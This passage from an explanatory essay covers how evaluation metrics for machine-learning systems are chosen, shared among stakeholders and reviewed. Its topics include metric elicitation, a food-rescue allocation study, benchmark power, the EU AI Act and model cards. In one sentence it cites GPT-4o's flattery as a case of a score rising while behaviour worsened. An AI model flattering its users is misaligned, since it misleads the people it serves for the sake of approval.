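The other main objection is that field studies take too long. A developer who produces a new version every few weeks can't wait a year to see whether users' skills decline. Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest using programs that simulate users, such as a junior engineer close to a deadline, to predict long-term effects in days. In the medical trial, however, simulated conversations did not predict the difficulties that real people had. Their proposal addresses this risk by requiring developers to check simulators against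 field data first and forbidding them to approve a release on simulated results alone. Developers would therefore use simulation to decide which field studies to run, and would still need to run them.

Lasting ability is also not the right outcome for every system. A school that buys an AI tutor wants students who can manage without it, but a traveller who translates a menu only needs to know what it says and doesn't have to learn the language. The bank is somewhere in between. Its clerks may never need to review every payment unaided, but they do need to recognise fraud that the model has missed. The bank could test this each year by giving them a batch of old payments without the model's scores.

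## Deciding who chooses the metric

People may disagree about the bank's error costs and targets, which have so far been treated as one person's choice. The fraud team may want to block more payments, the call centre may want fewer complaints, and the shopkeeper who loses a sale may not have been consulted. Whoever sets the weights settles these conflicts. The people who could set them differ in what they know, what they stand to gain and what entitles them to decide.

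| Candidate | Knows most about | Stands to gain | Authority to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | What the data and metrics can measure | A high score and an early release | Control of the code, but no mandate from the people affected |
| The organisation deploying the system | The decision, the budget and the alternatives | Savings, sales and fewer complaints | Responsibility for the decision |
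| Domain experts | What usually follows from each error | Less tedious work, or protection from blame | Professional duties to patients or clients |
| Affected people | What an error does to their own lives | Fewer of the errors that hurt them | A claim to a say in what happens to them |
| Regulators | Harm across many organisations | Avoiding scandals | The law |

Developers often choose the metric by default, because they need one before anyone else thinks to ask for it. The organisation using the system is accountable for its decisions, which is a good reason to give it the final say. But it may bear little of the harm those decisions cause, as when a bank wrongly blocks a customer's payment and loses hardly anything itself.

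A surgeon may know how often a biopsy causes an infection, but not how many infections a patient should risk to avoid a late diagnosis. Patients know better what they would accept, although someone whose cancer was missed may not speak for someone who had needless surgery. Only regulators can set rules that every clinic must follow, but they are the furthest removed from the work of any one clinic.

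It therefore makes more sense to divide the choice than to leave it to one group. Developers can work out which combinations of errors are achievable, experts can explain the consequences of each error, and the people who would be affected can judge how much each one matters. The organisation then decides, within the law, and takes responsibility for the result.

### Metric elicitation

Few people have ever thought about errors as a ratio. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) proposed asking them for comparisons instead. A person sees how many right and wrong answers each of two classifiers would give, and picks the classifier she prefers. A search then finds the weights that fit her choices.

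The simplest version searches for a threshold, since each threshold implies one ratio of harms:

1. Take a model that estimates each patient's risk, and work out the error profiles at five evenly spaced thresholds.
2. Show the person each neighbouring pair of profiles and ask which she prefers.
3. Keep the half of the range around her favourite.
4. Repeat within that half until the range is narrow enough.
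5. Convert the threshold in the middle of the range, t, into a ratio, c = (1 − t) / t.

Suppose a calibrated model estimates the risk of cancer for 1,000 patients, 150 of whom have it.

| Threshold | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 850 |
| 6.25% | 12 | 262 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 171 |
| 18.75% | 30 | 120 |
| 25% | 41 | 81 |
| 37.5% | 56 | 46 |
| 50% | 74 | 24 |
| 75% | 105 | 5 |
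| 100% | 150 | 0 |

A doctor compares profiles that show the counts of cancers found and false alarms, but not the thresholds that produced them. The first round covers thresholds of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. She prefers the 25% profile to the 0% one, which would send everybody for a biopsy, and to the 50% one, because the 25% threshold finds 33 more cancers with only 57 more false alarms. Her best threshold is therefore between 0% and 50%.

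In the second round she prefers a threshold of 12.5% to one of 25%, accepting 90 more false alarms to find 20 more cancers, so the range narrows to between 0% and 25%. In the third she prefers 12.5% to 18.75%, accepting 5.7 more false alarms for each extra cancer found, but refuses to go down to 6.25%, which would add 10.1 for each. The range is now 6.25% to 18.75%, and its middle, 12.5%, implies that a missed cancer is as bad as seven false alarms. Two more rounds would narrow the range to about three percentage points.

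The search can safely discard half the range each time because, for a fixed ratio, total harm falls as the threshold approaches its best value and rises beyond it. If a profile beats both its neighbours, the best threshold must lie between those two neighbours. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can make the number of questions grow more slowly with the desired precision. They also extend the search to metrics such as F1.

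The method assumes that the doctor already has an "innate" metric, that it depends only on the counts, and that she answers wrongly only when two profiles are almost equally good to her. If she answers an easy question carelessly, the search may permanently discard the half that contains her real threshold. The counts also don't show who is harmed, for example whether a model misses cancers only in older patients.

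Hiranandani and colleagues tested the search on simulated people who met these assumptions. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try it with real people, asking ten of them about a cancer test. Judging by their answers, six people considered a missed cancer as bad as six or seven false alarms, two considered it as bad as about two false alarms, and two considered it as bad as about 31.

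The weights correctly predicted an average of 91% of each person's choices in 15 new comparisons, with a range from 73% to 100%. But Ali and colleagues had no baseline, and a crude rule, such as always picking the profile with fewer missed cancers, might have done nearly as well. The interviews are better evidence for the method. All ten people knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence by how much, and they found comparing profiles easier than naming a ratio. They also wanted to know more about the financial and emotional effects of each error, which is a reason to have experts explain those effects first.

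### Sharing out donated food

In a project with 412 Food Rescue, preferences turned out to be less settled than the method assumes. 412 Food Rescue is a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to charities. Its dispatchers picked the charities by hand, often for convenience, and a fifth of the charities received 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year helping the people involved design a rule for ranking the charities (*WeBuildAI*, 2019). Designing an allocation rule, like designing an evaluation metric, means deciding what should count and how much.

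The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from charities, six volunteers and six donors. Each participant chose between two imaginary charities 40 to 50 times, and a model learned from those choices how much weight the participant gave to factors such as travel time, poverty and the time since the last donation. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 who completed the project, ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rule.

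For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible charities. A charity earns one point for each charity ranked below it (the Borda count), and a dispatcher chooses from the 12 with the most points. The participants also decided how much weight each group's votes should carry. On average, they gave 46% of the weight to the staff, who see the whole operation, 24% to the charities, 19% to the volunteers and 11% to the donors. This gave each staff member about five times as much influence as each volunteer or charity worker.

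Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 past donations under the new rule.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between charities (Gini index; 0 is equal, 100 is one charity getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of charities that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

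Equality alone is easy to achieve, since picking charities at random gave a Gini index of 32. It is more impressive that the rule also shortened the drives and sent more food to poor areas. But a replay can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips. Lee and colleagues also didn't compare the rule with one that developers had written alone, so the gains may come more from having an explicit rule than from who wrote it.

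Participation brought out facts that no donation record contained. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but many did not. Staff members also found that they disagreed about whether to favour large or mid-sized charities.

Lee and colleagues also got different answers depending on how they asked the question. One staff member gave priority to poverty and income when she wrote a rule, but to travel time when she compared pairs, a task that reminded her of daily work. A volunteer favoured small charities in some early answers and large ones in others, then concluded while writing a rule that size shouldn't matter. People like these had no innate metric to find, so a team that uses metric elicitation should show people the weights it has inferred and some decisions that follow from them, and let them change their minds.

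The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these recipients rarely know where the food comes from and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so charity workers spoke on their behalf. All but one of the participants were white. The project shared control among the people who run the service, which achieves less than giving control to those who depend on it.

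### When users want the false positives

A case from Northeastern University was much simpler to run because the users already checked the system's output every week. Pregnancy Justice, an American legal advocacy group, tracks criminal cases against pregnant people, and a classifier finds news articles for its staff to review. The Data Culture Group's *Beyond Accuracy* describes what happened when the developers found that about two in five of these articles were irrelevant.

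Retraining the model on the staff's own labels cut the false positive rate from 55% to about 10%. Replacing its simple word counts with larger language models brought at most a small further improvement and took 18 to 353 times as long. After discussing the results with the staff, the developers decided that the gain did not justify the computing time and carbon emissions. Computing time seems the stronger reason, since the emissions in the results table are given in milligrams.

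The third remedy was to raise the threshold, which would have removed more irrelevant articles but also lost some relevant ones. The staff objected because they wanted to keep the false positives. Articles about related policies and prosecutions helped them understand the context of the cases.

Precision had counted each of those articles as a failure. More testing on the same labels could not have corrected this, because the labels allowed only "relevant" and "not relevant". A third label for useful background would let the developers measure what the staff value and count the articles that are of no use. The case study doesn't report whether the staff's work improved, and the people facing prosecution were not consulted, so it is evidence only about users' needs.

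### Who controls the benchmarks

Pregnancy Justice could change how its developers judged one classifier, but buyers of general-purpose models usually rely on public benchmarks that others designed. Branford and Kraft argue that this arrangement concentrates power. High scores bring prestige, citations, trust and investment, and reaching them takes computing power that few laboratories can afford. A few elite institutions also create the most influential benchmarks, and so decide what counts as progress. Everyone else must work towards goals they did not set, or accept that their work will attract less notice.

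Most popular benchmarks for language models test only English. Paying for data in other languages therefore does little to raise a developer's scores, and researchers who specialise in those languages get less recognition. Branford and Kraft call this an avoidable structural injustice, drawing on the philosophers Iris Marion Young and Maeve McKeown. It can arise without anyone intending it, but powerful companies could change it and have not.

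One defence of benchmarks is that they are open to small teams as well as large companies. AlexNet, for example, came from a small university team and beat its rivals on ImageNet. Without public scores, buyers would probably rely more on reputation, which would help the largest companies even more.

Branford and Kraft reply that smaller groups can contribute improvements, but that rich companies are best placed to profit from them through scale and marketing. Anyone can also publish a benchmark, but few become standards. The defence is therefore good on who can compete on benchmarks, but much weaker on who decides what they measure. It also depends on entrants having equal access to the test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark made by Epoch AI, and neither company disclosed this until OpenAI had announced a model with a high score on it. Only a verbal agreement barred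 OpenAI from training on the problems. Branford and Kraft have no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but its rivals had no way to check.

Their argument does not show how much of the concentration comes from benchmarks. Large models would be expensive to build even if nobody ranked them. Giving outsiders a say over test questions and metrics would address the part that benchmarks cause, while keeping the public scores that help newcomers.

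### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will soon require developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, to declare each system's level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in its instructions for use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page also requires such a system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life.

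The Act names no metric and no minimum score. *Recital 74*, one of its explanatory passages, says that the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. *Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, accordingly lists the suitability of accuracy thresholds among the points that need to be judged in context. Providers, the companies that put systems on the market, make that judgement first, and regulators may later disagree.

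Several bodies are supposed to fill in the detail:

- The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and issue guidelines on applying the article.
- The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes them, a provider that follows them gets a presumption of conformity, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. A regulator will then start from the assumption that the provider has met the duty.
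- National agencies can publish advice. Spain's AESIA, for example, offers a guide that is not legally binding.

The standard on accuracy is at an early stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives the standard's starting date as 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as covering terms, requirements and guidance for any sector. A standard that broad is unlikely to specify how many false alarms a hospital should accept for each cancer found.

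The European Union postponed the duties partly because the standards were delayed. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

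Declaring a metric lets buyers question it, but does not make it a good one. The maker of the clinic's model A could truthfully declare an accuracy of 98.5%, even though the model misses half of the people who are ill. A regulator could object that accuracy is not the "relevant" metric for screening. Article 15 does not require the maker to consult patients.

### Objections to participation

People without technical training seem able to choose a metric, though developers may doubt it. None of the participants in the food project had a background in programming. Yet for the 14 people with full results, models trained on their comparisons matched an average of 83% of their answers to new questions, and the rules they wrote by hand matched 78%. The worst trained model matched only 56%, so the method didn't work for everyone. People do need help with the format. In the cancer study, they struggled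 with questions about probabilities and asked for percentages alongside the counts. But they didn't need to know any formulas to judge whether finding nine more cancers is worth 51 more false alarms.

The time and effort required is a more serious objection. The food project took a year, and eight of the 23 participants dropped out because their jobs or schedules changed. Other methods are less demanding. The search in the cancer study needs about 20 comparisons from each person, and Pregnancy Justice's staff gave most of their feedback by doing their normal work. A team can also skip the exercise when, as with the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, no plausible weights would change its choice.

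Critics of participation also worry that it may be a token gesture. Branford and Kraft warn that companies may invite marginalised communities to help improve scores on existing metrics while ignoring those communities' own standards of success. They report the complaint that voting sites such as Arena present themselves as democratic while companies collect free labour from the voters. An organisation can answer these criticisms only by giving up some control. It can announce before the consultation which decisions the participants will control, and afterwards publish what it changed and what it refused to change. In the food project, the participants' models did produce the rankings, but one volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

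People may still disagree after a sincere consultation. Rebecca Lynn Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, proposes that evaluations of generative AI report the distribution of values instead of a single verdict. That is a fair way to describe a divided public, but a clinic still has to choose one model to buy.

The model a group chooses can depend on how its members' views are combined. Suppose the ten people in the cancer study had to choose between the clinic's two screening models, where B is better if a missed case is worse than about 9.2 false alarms. Eight would choose A and two would choose B. The median of their ratios is 6.6, which also favours A. The average is 10.5, which favours B, because two people gave very high ratios. Averaging their thresholds and converting the result to a ratio gives about 5.5, which favours A.

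Majority voting gives each person the same influence, while averaging the ratios gives more to people with extreme views. The extra influence may be right if those two people know something about late diagnosis that the others don't, but not if they misread the question. The clinic should ask them for their reasons before combining the answers, and choose how to combine the answers before it knows which model each method favours.

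## Reviewing the metric during a project

A metric can stop fitting its context of use, even if patients and staff chose it together. Suppose the clinic gives a second blood test to everyone its screening model flags, and a year later replaces that test with a biopsy. Each false alarm then does more harm, so model B may no longer be the better choice. A routine metric check would not catch this, because it only confirms that the code, the test data and the score are in order. Somebody also has to ask regularly whether the score still reflects what the clinic cares about, which is a form of reflective practice.

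### Where the idea comes from

The idea draws heavily on Schoen (1983), who studied how professionals such as engineers, doctors and town planners think. Schoen distinguishes problem solving (finding the best way to reach a fixed goal) from problem setting (deciding what the goal is and what the problem includes). Once planners have decided which road to build, standard techniques help them build it well. But if the road unexpectedly destroys a neighbourhood, they have to reconsider what they were trying to achieve, and better road-building techniques can't settle that.

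A team building a screening model sets the problem when it decides that a missed case counts as much as 19 false alarms, then solves it by picking the model with the highest net benefit. According to Schoen, skilled professionals reconsider the problem while working on it, often because a result surprises them. Less careful ones leave out the parts of the problem that their technique can't handle. A machine learning team does this if it drops the test cases that its annotators find hard to label.

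Agre (1997), who trained in AI before becoming a social scientist, proposed a "critical technical practice" in which researchers whose technical work keeps getting stuck look for the cause, which may be a mistaken assumption rather than a lack of skill. For example, when the car-finance company CarCorp failed to predict credit scores, its team could have asked why it was predicting them at all.

Agre also recalls that the only criticism colleagues accepted was a system that performed better on the same problem. That rule makes a bad metric hard to challenge, because scoring well on a metric can't show that it is wrong. But questioning assumptions is hard even for people who set out to do it. Agre and a colleague built programs as alternatives to the standard AI methods of the time, and later found that the programs repeated some of the same confusions. That difficulty is a good reason to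 have someone from outside the team review a metric.

In *Reflective Design* (2005), Sengers, Boehner and colleagues at Cornell University define reflection as becoming aware of unconscious assumptions so that people can choose whether to keep them. They think designers should reflect throughout a project, without waiting for a surprise or an impasse, and should involve users in that reflection. This matters for metrics because a score can rise smoothly while the system gets worse, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery.

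One of their projects was a program for couples in long-distance relationships. Each partner had a small circle on their computer screen, and clicking it turned the other's circle red for a while. Server records showed that at least some of the five couples used it heavily, so it was a success by that measure. The couples also kept daily logbooks, in which they could invent their own rating scales. One participant invented a scale for whether the program was "driving us apart" and gave it 4 out of 7. The logbooks also contained specific suggestions, such as adding sound, that click counts could not have provided. Five couples are too few to show how well the program worked, but their logbooks raised the question of whether it could drive couples apart, which its designers had not asked.

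### A record for the clinic

Before training, a team can write down the purpose, the metric, the alternatives it rejected and what would count against its choice. Because it has no scores yet, it can't simply pick the metric that favours its finished model. For each of the six assumptions that Hutchinson and colleagues identified, the team can also note what its metric leaves out and who will look into that separately.

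During development, the team reads two kinds of output that the score misrepresents:

- Failures that the metric ignores. The clinic's net benefit would be the same if all 20 people model B missed were over 75, or if they were spread across all ages.
- Successes that the metric overrates. As with the sepsis alerts, flagging someone whom a doctor has already diagnosed still counts as a true positive.

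Suppose 60 of the ill people had already been diagnosed and both models flagged all of them. Leaving them out lowers B's net benefit from 0.0139 to 0.0079 and A's from 0.0097 to 0.0037. The clinic would still prefer B, but its case for screening would be much weaker. Teams that model their work on research papers are likely to skip this check. Hutchinson and colleagues noticed that the papers in their sample typically neither analysed errors nor showed examples of what a model did.

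After release, the team reopens the choice on fixed dates, to catch gradual changes, and whenever certain events occur. The clinic's whole record might fit on a page:

| Stage | Entry | The clinic's record |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Purpose | Find ill people who have no diagnosis yet; everyone flagged gets a second blood test |
| | Without the model | The clinic screens nobody |
| | Metric | Net benefit at a 5% threshold, so a missed case counts as 19 false alarms; patients and doctors agreed on this ratio |
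| | Rejected alternatives | Accuracy, because calling everyone healthy scores 98%; F1, because the weight it gives a missed case depends on how good the model is |
| | What would count against the choice | People who have had a false alarm think the ratio is far too high; the second test becomes riskier |
| During development | Result | Model B scores 0.0139 and model A 0.0097; A would win at a ratio below about 9.2 |
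| | Monthly reading | Every missed case in the test set, 50 false alarms and 50 correct flags |
| After release | Review dates | After three months, then every year |
| | Events that reopen the choice | A new version of the model; a new follow-up test; fewer than one in ten flagged people turn out to be ill |
| | Action | The head of screening compares A and B again within a month, and may suspend B |

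The figure of one in ten is roughly the share of people flagged by B who would be ill when the two models tie. That share is currently about 19%. If the illness became half as common, B would find 90 ill people in 10,000 and raise 792 false alarms, while A would find 50 and raise about 50. About 10% of the people B flagged would then be ill, and B would raise 18.6 extra false alarms for each extra ill person it found, close to the 19 at which the models tie. The models would also tie at about 10% if the illness stayed equally common but B raised more false alarms, so the clinic can reconsider its choice without knowing why the share fell.

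### How product teams evaluate now

Few teams seem to keep such records. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025. The interviewees worked on products built on language models, in fields such as health care, law and education, and only six described documenting their evaluation methods for later use. One of the six, whose team kept "metrics cards" with standard definitions, wanted a record of why the team had chosen each measure, and said that people were not used to documenting things.

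Most relied on judgement. Twelve started with "vibe checks", informal tests of whether the outputs felt right, and 15 worked with experts such as lawyers. Thirteen also used automated tests, but one described standard benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for their product.

Fourteen participants described turning vague qualities into criteria. One noted which outputs they liked or disliked, worked out why, and used the reasons as criteria. Office politics also affected which metrics teams chose. One team chose "groundedness", meaning whether a customer's documents support the answer, because colleagues objected to it least. Another team reported F1 because it gave colleagues one number to follow, even if they did not know what F1 was.

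The most common problem, experienced by 17 of the 19, was that teams could not work out from the results what to fix. A young Black woman who tested one chatbot found it patronising. The developers had not noticed this and accepted that she was right, but they could not tell whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona or the length of its replies. Low scores are hard to act on for the same reason, because the fault may lie in the model, the prompt, the search for documents or several of these. A member of the groundedness team asked what they would do if the score came out at 0.5, and whether they would withdraw the product. The only answer was that they would monitor trends.

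van der Maden and colleagues suggest three remedies. A team can write down, for each part of the product, the most likely failure, how it would notice that failure and what it could change. It can keep notes on what it observes and discuss them regularly. It can also change one thing at a time and measure the effect. The first remedy would have helped the groundedness team most, because it links a result to an action before the result arrives. Changing one thing at a time makes causes easier to find, but it can miss repairs that need two changes together, as the AI agent that searched for better image models did.

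Van der Maden and colleagues also argue that unpredictable systems make intuitive checks necessary, and that better metrics won't replace them. This is plausible for finding problems that nobody has listed. But the study relies on what interviewees said they did, so it can't show that teams who rely on intuition build better products. The researchers recruited partly through professional networks and conferences, which probably attracted people with an unusual interest in evaluation, so documentation may be even rarer elsewhere. They also cite an earlier survey at Microsoft, a much larger and richer organisation than most of those in their study, in which 46.5% of respondents reported choosing metrics ad hoc.

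### Model cards

The best-known form of written record is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It is a short public document that explains how developers trained and tested a model, what the model is for and where it may fail. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as of October 2022. The table gives the share of cards with each section filled in.

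| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more willing to describe how they built a model than how well it worked. When they did report results, they usually gave only averages over the whole test set. The researchers' software found sections by searching for keywords, so it may have missed some. More than half of the models on the site had no card, although the models with cards received 90.5% of downloads.

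*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a newer but much smaller study, found more complete cards. Of the 100 it examined from the same site, over 90% included evaluation metrics and about 60% named uses that the model was not suited to. Developers may have improved their cards, but the two studies selected cards and defined sections differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

A complete card also doesn't show that anyone thought about its contents. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) collected cards for the 10,000 most downloaded models and found that most were incomplete and some were barely altered copies of others. In Liang and colleagues' sample, model-building software had apparently written 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. A language model can now draft the whole document, as in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). This may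 save time on factual entries such as the licence or the training data. But a language model can't report a team's reasons for rejecting a metric if the team never discussed them.

### What evaluation costs the people tested

Reviewing a metric usually means collecting more data, which can harm the people it comes from. Suppose the clinic wants to know how many ill people model B misses in use. B classifies 9,036 of every 10,000 people as healthy, and 20 of those 9,036 are ill. If the clinic retested 500 of them at random, it would find about one missed case on average, and the other 499 people would have had a needless blood test. Checking medical records for later diagnoses would avoid these blood tests, but the clinic would have to wait longer for the answer.

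Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, describe this choice with a formula:

value of an evaluation = expected information − expected ethical harm − expected cost

The harm is a weighted sum over values such as privacy and fairness. A team compares several evaluations and picks the one that scores highest. The team has to forecast all three terms, because nobody knows in advance what a test will reveal or whom it will hurt.

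In 2012 Facebook changed the ranking of posts for more than 600,000 users for a week, without asking or telling them, to study how friends' emotions affect people. Critics objected that the company had deliberately given some users a more negative feed. Facebook could have avoided this by asking for volunteers, but volunteers may differ from other users, so it would have learned less. Some scholars defended the experiment by noting that people often object to a random comparison of two versions even when nobody knows which is better and a company could give either one to everybody. This is a fair defence of comparing versions, but it doesn't explain why users shouldn't know they are in an experiment.

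Other evaluations put workers or bystanders at risk. People who test a chatbot for harmful outputs have to read and label disturbing material. Carmakers that test self-driving systems on public roads expose other drivers to the systems' mistakes.

Like other weighted sums, the formula combines things that have no common unit, and its total can hide who bears the harm. Gupta and colleagues present the framework as a prompt for reflection, and it works better as a list of questions than as a calculation. For the clinic, it raises the problem that silent running would keep doctors from seeing warnings that might have helped their patients. The clinic should decide beforehand whether any warnings are urgent enough to pass on. Ethics boards review medical trials before they start, and Gupta and colleagues cite proposals for similar boards to review companies' online experiments.

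### Whether reflection changes decisions

There is little evidence that reflective exercises change what teams build. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) reviewed 37 publications about tools meant to help developers deal with ethical problems. Most evaluations tested whether people could use a tool, not whether it changed how they developed systems. A documentation form, for example, might be easy to fill in but do nothing to prevent the misuse of data. The researchers chose the publications for variety and used only public documents, so companies may have better evidence that they haven't released.

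In one of the few experiments on documentation, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or none, and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. Weekly downloads rose moderately for the models with new cards. This suggests that documentation attracts users. It doesn't show whether documentation helps them choose a suitable model, or whether writing it leads developers to reconsider a metric.

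The evidence that examining a model's failures can change a decision is somewhat better. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after engineers examined the problems its model kept failing. But this is a single case with no comparison group, and OpenAI already suspected that something was wrong.

A stronger test would randomly assign some teams to keep a metric record, then compare how often each group changed its metric and how well its systems worked in use. The scoping study notes that changes in tools and working practices make such trials difficult, but that researchers in schools and hospitals run them under similar conditions. It also cites research showing that company incentives can hinder documentation and that firms can use impact assessments to further their own interests. A trial should therefore record whether anyone on the team had the power to act on what they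 found.

### Objections to regular reviews

Developers may object that all this slows them down. The cards that Liang and colleagues wrote took about 40 minutes each, and reading 100 outputs at two minutes each takes more than three hours. A team can do that once a month but not after every experiment, especially when an AI agent runs a new one every few minutes. Reviews also tend to grow. Since 1970, American law has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their plans, and critics quoted by Gupta and colleagues complain that these studies now delay clean-energy projects. The effort should therefore depend on what is at stake, so a program that suggests wallpaper might need only a few lines. Skipping reviews can also cause problems. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees described evaluations that revealed problems so late that the company released the product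 anyway and never fixed them.

Another objection to changing the metric is serious if a team has kept only the old scores, because it then can't tell whether a system has improved. A team that has kept the outputs and the labels can usually recalculate old results under the new metric. The clinic could lower its ratio from 19 to 9 and see from the stored counts that A now narrowly beats B. Changing the labels takes more work, because somebody has to relabel the old cases, or at least a sample of them.

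Changing the metric also gives a team a chance to cheat, perhaps without meaning to, by adopting whichever metric makes its latest version look best. Deciding on changes before seeing any results would prevent this, but the team needs to look at results to reflect on the metric. It can instead revise the metric after reading one set of cases, then compare models on a fresh set. It should also report the old metric alongside the new one for a while, so that outsiders can see how much of an improvement comes from the change of metric.

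The objection that reviews become box-ticking has the most evidence, including the copied and machine-written model cards. The American environmental law has a similar weakness, since it requires agencies to consider the effects of their plans but not to choose the least harmful one. Critics also say that agencies predict those effects poorly and rarely check them afterwards. Staff can fill a metric record with empty phrases just as easily. If the clinic wrote only "monitor performance", no result would require it to act. An entry such as "fewer than one in ten flagged people turn out to be ill" is harder to ignore, because staff can check it against their own records and the head of screening has to act if it comes true.
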